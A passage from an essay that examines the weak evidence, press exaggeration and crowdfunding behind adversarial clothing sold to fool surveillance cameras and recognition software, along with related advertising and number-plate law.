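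Tests on people bring other difficulties. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on patterned hats, clothes and glasses. Six had tested their objects on 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10 people, and the number for the seventh was unknown. Many volunteers were the researchers or their colleagues. None of the papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval, although American researchers must consult an ethics board when they experiment on people. A proper test would need that approval and more volunteers, and both take time.

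Albert and colleagues chose these seven papers partly because the press had covered them widely, so they may not represent the whole field, though they are typical of the work the public is most likely to have heard of.

Some testers get around the lack of access. In the blog post *The Camouflage Hoodie*, rawveg (2026) reports that Bill Swearingen, founder of noRecognition, extracted detection models from camera hardware, including a YOLOv5 model from Flock cameras. If that is right, Flock is probably the unnamed manufacturer of the surveillance camera detector in his simulations, which would make them more relevant to Flock's product than the earlier accounts suggested. But even with the model, a tester lacks the operator's settings and can't see what Flock's servers do with the footage.

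Contracts may also prevent outside testing. For example, a vendor might forbid police forces to lend their cameras to outsiders, though this is a guess about the terms of such contracts.

The companies that make the cameras could easily test a patterned hoodie, but they have little reason to publish the result. Publishing would advertise a weakness if the hoodie worked, and the details would help the next designer if it failed. A company that claimed no pattern could fool its cameras would need evidence for that too, as IntelliVision found. When Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told Anderson that his company is "so transparent about the business", he was talking about who owns, stores and shares the data, not how often the cameras miss a car.

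### One volunteer and a headline

In 2018, researchers described an "invisible mask", a cap that shines infrared light onto the wearer's face. According to Albert and colleagues, the researchers tested it in front of a camera on one person. The researchers said they had so few volunteers because they couldn't accept the medical risks of pointing infrared light at people's faces.

The website Boing Boing reported that the light could fool recognition software "into thinking anyone is anyone else". A test on one wearer can't support "anyone", because software recognises some faces much more easily than others. The headline left out this limit, which the paper had stated.

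The printed shirts made by Wu and colleagues were also oversold. One person wore them in the physical test, and they worked about half the time at best. The paper's title promised an "invisibility cloak", and an online shop used the same name. Ars Technica's headline said that some shirts "hide you from cameras". Albert and colleagues concede that journalists often exaggerate and that neither group claimed to have invented a cloak or mask of invisibility. They still hold the researchers partly responsible, because people in real danger may act on public claims that go further than the tests.

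More recent coverage often changes both the type of software and the strength of the claim. The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe* describes the purpose of Cap_able's knitwear as "fooling facial recognition software", although the company tests it on an object detector. The Week opens by saying that the right garment can make its wearer invisible to face recognition. It quotes a warning that a test on one object detector can't prove this, but only further down, so readers who stop after the first paragraph miss it.

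Some journalists covered noRecognition carefully. TechSpot wrote that the project "is testing whether" patterns can interfere with the software, and attributed the claim of success to Swearingen. Bitdefender, however, described the patterns as capable of defeating the algorithms built into surveillance cameras. Jalopnik wrote that the crowdfunding page showed a T-shirt with "Flock-fooling patterns", although the object that had fooled a Flock camera was a car. Fast Company Middle East wrote that the brand promises patterns "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models", but the same article quoted Swearingen as saying that the search for one pattern that works on many models was still under way.

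Designers can also benefit from a vague description in the press. Dezeen's *Five anti-AI designs that give an element of control back to humans* describes Simon Weckert's patterned shirt as a way for its wearer "to be undetectable". An article that said "undetectable by one program at four metres" would attract fewer readers and probably fewer customers. The effect on sales is hard to measure, and these examples show only how the wording changes.

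Failures get much less attention. Albert and colleagues note that a paper about an unsuccessful attack may be unpublishable. *Physical Adversarial Attacks vs the Sim to Real Gap*, a blog post from Two Six Technologies, describes two designs that worked in simulation but failed when physically built. One used duct tape, and the other used cardboard squares that wouldn't stay in place or keep facing the camera. The researcher took "a completely different route" for the published paper. Few researchers blog about such failures, so people who read only the papers will think that printed patterns work more often than they do.

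Swearingen's failed attempts could help buyers. rawveg, citing the security news site Dark Reading, reports that he tried shirts printed with text and with dozens of human faces before settling on dense geometric patterns. Adversarial Fashion and Urban Privacy sell shirts in these styles. His results don't necessarily apply to their products, which may be aimed at different software, but a published count of his failures would still give buyers more information than either label appears to have offered.

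### Pledges before proof

Swearingen launched noRecognition's crowdfunding campaign in the same week as the car demonstration of 7 August 2026, with a goal of $5,000. Fast Company Middle East reported that it had raised more than $40,000. By the Shared Security Podcast interview of 31 August, the total was over $130,000. On 4 September, with a day to go, the campaign had raised $194,103 from 1,138 people, according to rawveg. This was nearly 39 times the goal, or about $171 per backer.

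Backers had therefore pledged at least $130,000 before Donut Media's September video showed that the wrap had failed until the team covered the windows. They were mostly pledging for clothing, not a car wrap. Crowdfunding makes it even harder for buyers to check a claim, since they commit their money before they can handle the product or wear it in front of a camera.

A backer may still have made a reasonable choice. Swearingen had been open about the limits of his patterns, and he plans to spend the money on fabric, cameras and computing. He could use the cameras to collect the missing evidence. A test like the one described in the previous section needs some volunteers, a few cameras and a few days, and the nearly $200,000 the campaign raised should cover the cost.

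Others can't run that test on the project's best patterns, which it keeps off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them. The concern is justified, since retraining undid the protection of Fawkes and LowKey.

But secrecy also prevents replication, and an outsider can't tell a good secret pattern from a mediocre one. And it may not protect the patterns for long, because customers will wear them in front of the cameras they want to fool, and a camera operator can buy a hoodie. Giving each customer a different pattern should help, since an operator who photographs one hoodie doesn't have the other patterns. The retraining experiment suggests a limit to this, because a model trained on enough patterns from one program may learn to resist that program's other patterns.

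Swearingen could keep the patterns secret and still have them tested independently. He could lend a few garments to a laboratory that agreed to publish how often each pattern worked, and on which software, but no pictures of the patterns. He could also release an older pattern with its full results, so that others could at least check his method. Either would carry some risk of exposure, since a laboratory can leak and an old pattern may resemble new ones, but much less than posting his best work online.

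### Anger at the cameras

Many Americans are now angry enough about plate readers to break them. The broadcaster NPR reviewed local news reports and found that people had vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 states, Anderson reports. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, says that at least 100 cities have switched them off or cancelled contracts. Some of the anger comes from documented misuse. Police officers have used the system to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office used it to track a woman who may have had an abortion.

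This anger probably helps sell patterned clothing, but the timing alone can't prove it, and a survey of noRecognition's backers would be better evidence. Swearingen certainly appealed to it at Def Con. According to rawveg, the presentation opened with a slide saying that over 100 cameras had "logged your beautiful face" that day and that the audience couldn't opt out. The slide is about faces, which the project's published success rates don't cover.

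For many buyers, a visible protest may be enough, and its value doesn't depend on how often the clothes defeat recognition. Nick Tidball, who co-founded the clothing brand Vollebak, says in The Week that the clothes make "a powerful, public statement". Mozilla's review reports that advocates cite awareness as a central reason for their interest, and that critics also think the clothes are better at raising awareness than at changing anything.

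Customers who would buy the shirt whether or not it works also reduce the pressure on a label to test it. If they make up half of its customers, the label would lose at most half its sales after a bad test result. A good review may also only mean that the customer liked wearing the shirt.

Even the argument for protest sometimes depends on the product working. Kate Rose told The Irish Times that her clothes printed with number plates are like "disclosing a vulnerability", and that a system that fabric can fool shouldn't decide anything important. This is a serious argument about police technology, but it needs evidence that the fabric does fool the system. Security researchers who disclose a vulnerability normally show others how to confirm it.

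Brady O'Rourke, a Minnesota man whom Anderson interviewed, protests by walking to a busy street near his home a few times a week and holding a large yellow sign in front of a Flock camera. His method is easier to check because he can see whether the sign covers the lens.

On 6 August 2026, the day before the Def Con demonstration, Schneier wrote of adversarial clothing, "I don't want people to mistakenly rely on this stuff." Albert and colleagues provide evidence that this could happen, as several of them reported that advocates had asked for help using adversarial tools in dangerous situations. A dissident who goes to a meeting because he trusts his jumper could lose his freedom, even if most people who bought it only wanted to make a point.

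Schneier added that even a tested garment might stop working when the recognition software changes. The evidence on snoods and medical masks supports this. Testing is still useful, because buyers can at least learn what worked and when from a result with a date and a software version. But his advice is right for anyone in real danger, because it is risky to rely on a garment that may already have stopped working.

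### Advertising law and plate law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. Britain's advertising code requires marketers to hold evidence for objective claims. Under rules like these, a claim that YOLO labels the wearer a zebra would need a test on the relevant version of YOLO, and a claim that a jumper protects facial biometric data would need a test on face recognition. A slogan about confusing algorithms is harder to judge, because it names no algorithm and a buyer might reasonably take it as part of the art.

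IntelliVision sold recognition software, and it is unclear whether any regulator has yet acted against the maker of a garment or plate product over an untested claim. Such a case might be slow to arrive because regulators often learn about misleading advertisements from complaints, and a customer who never finds out that her scarf failed won't complain. The small size of many sellers might also delay a case. Yelo Pomelo told Mozilla that it had made 3,400 sales on Etsy in six years, and not all of those were products for confusing recognition software.

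Proof that a product works could also cause legal trouble for its seller. Tidball expects that clothing that defeated recognition could quickly become a political issue and might be banned. Some jurisdictions, including California, already ban such products for number plates. Publishing a careful test of a plate frame may satisfy the advertising rules, but if the test shows that the frame works, it also gives the state evidence that the frame is illegal.
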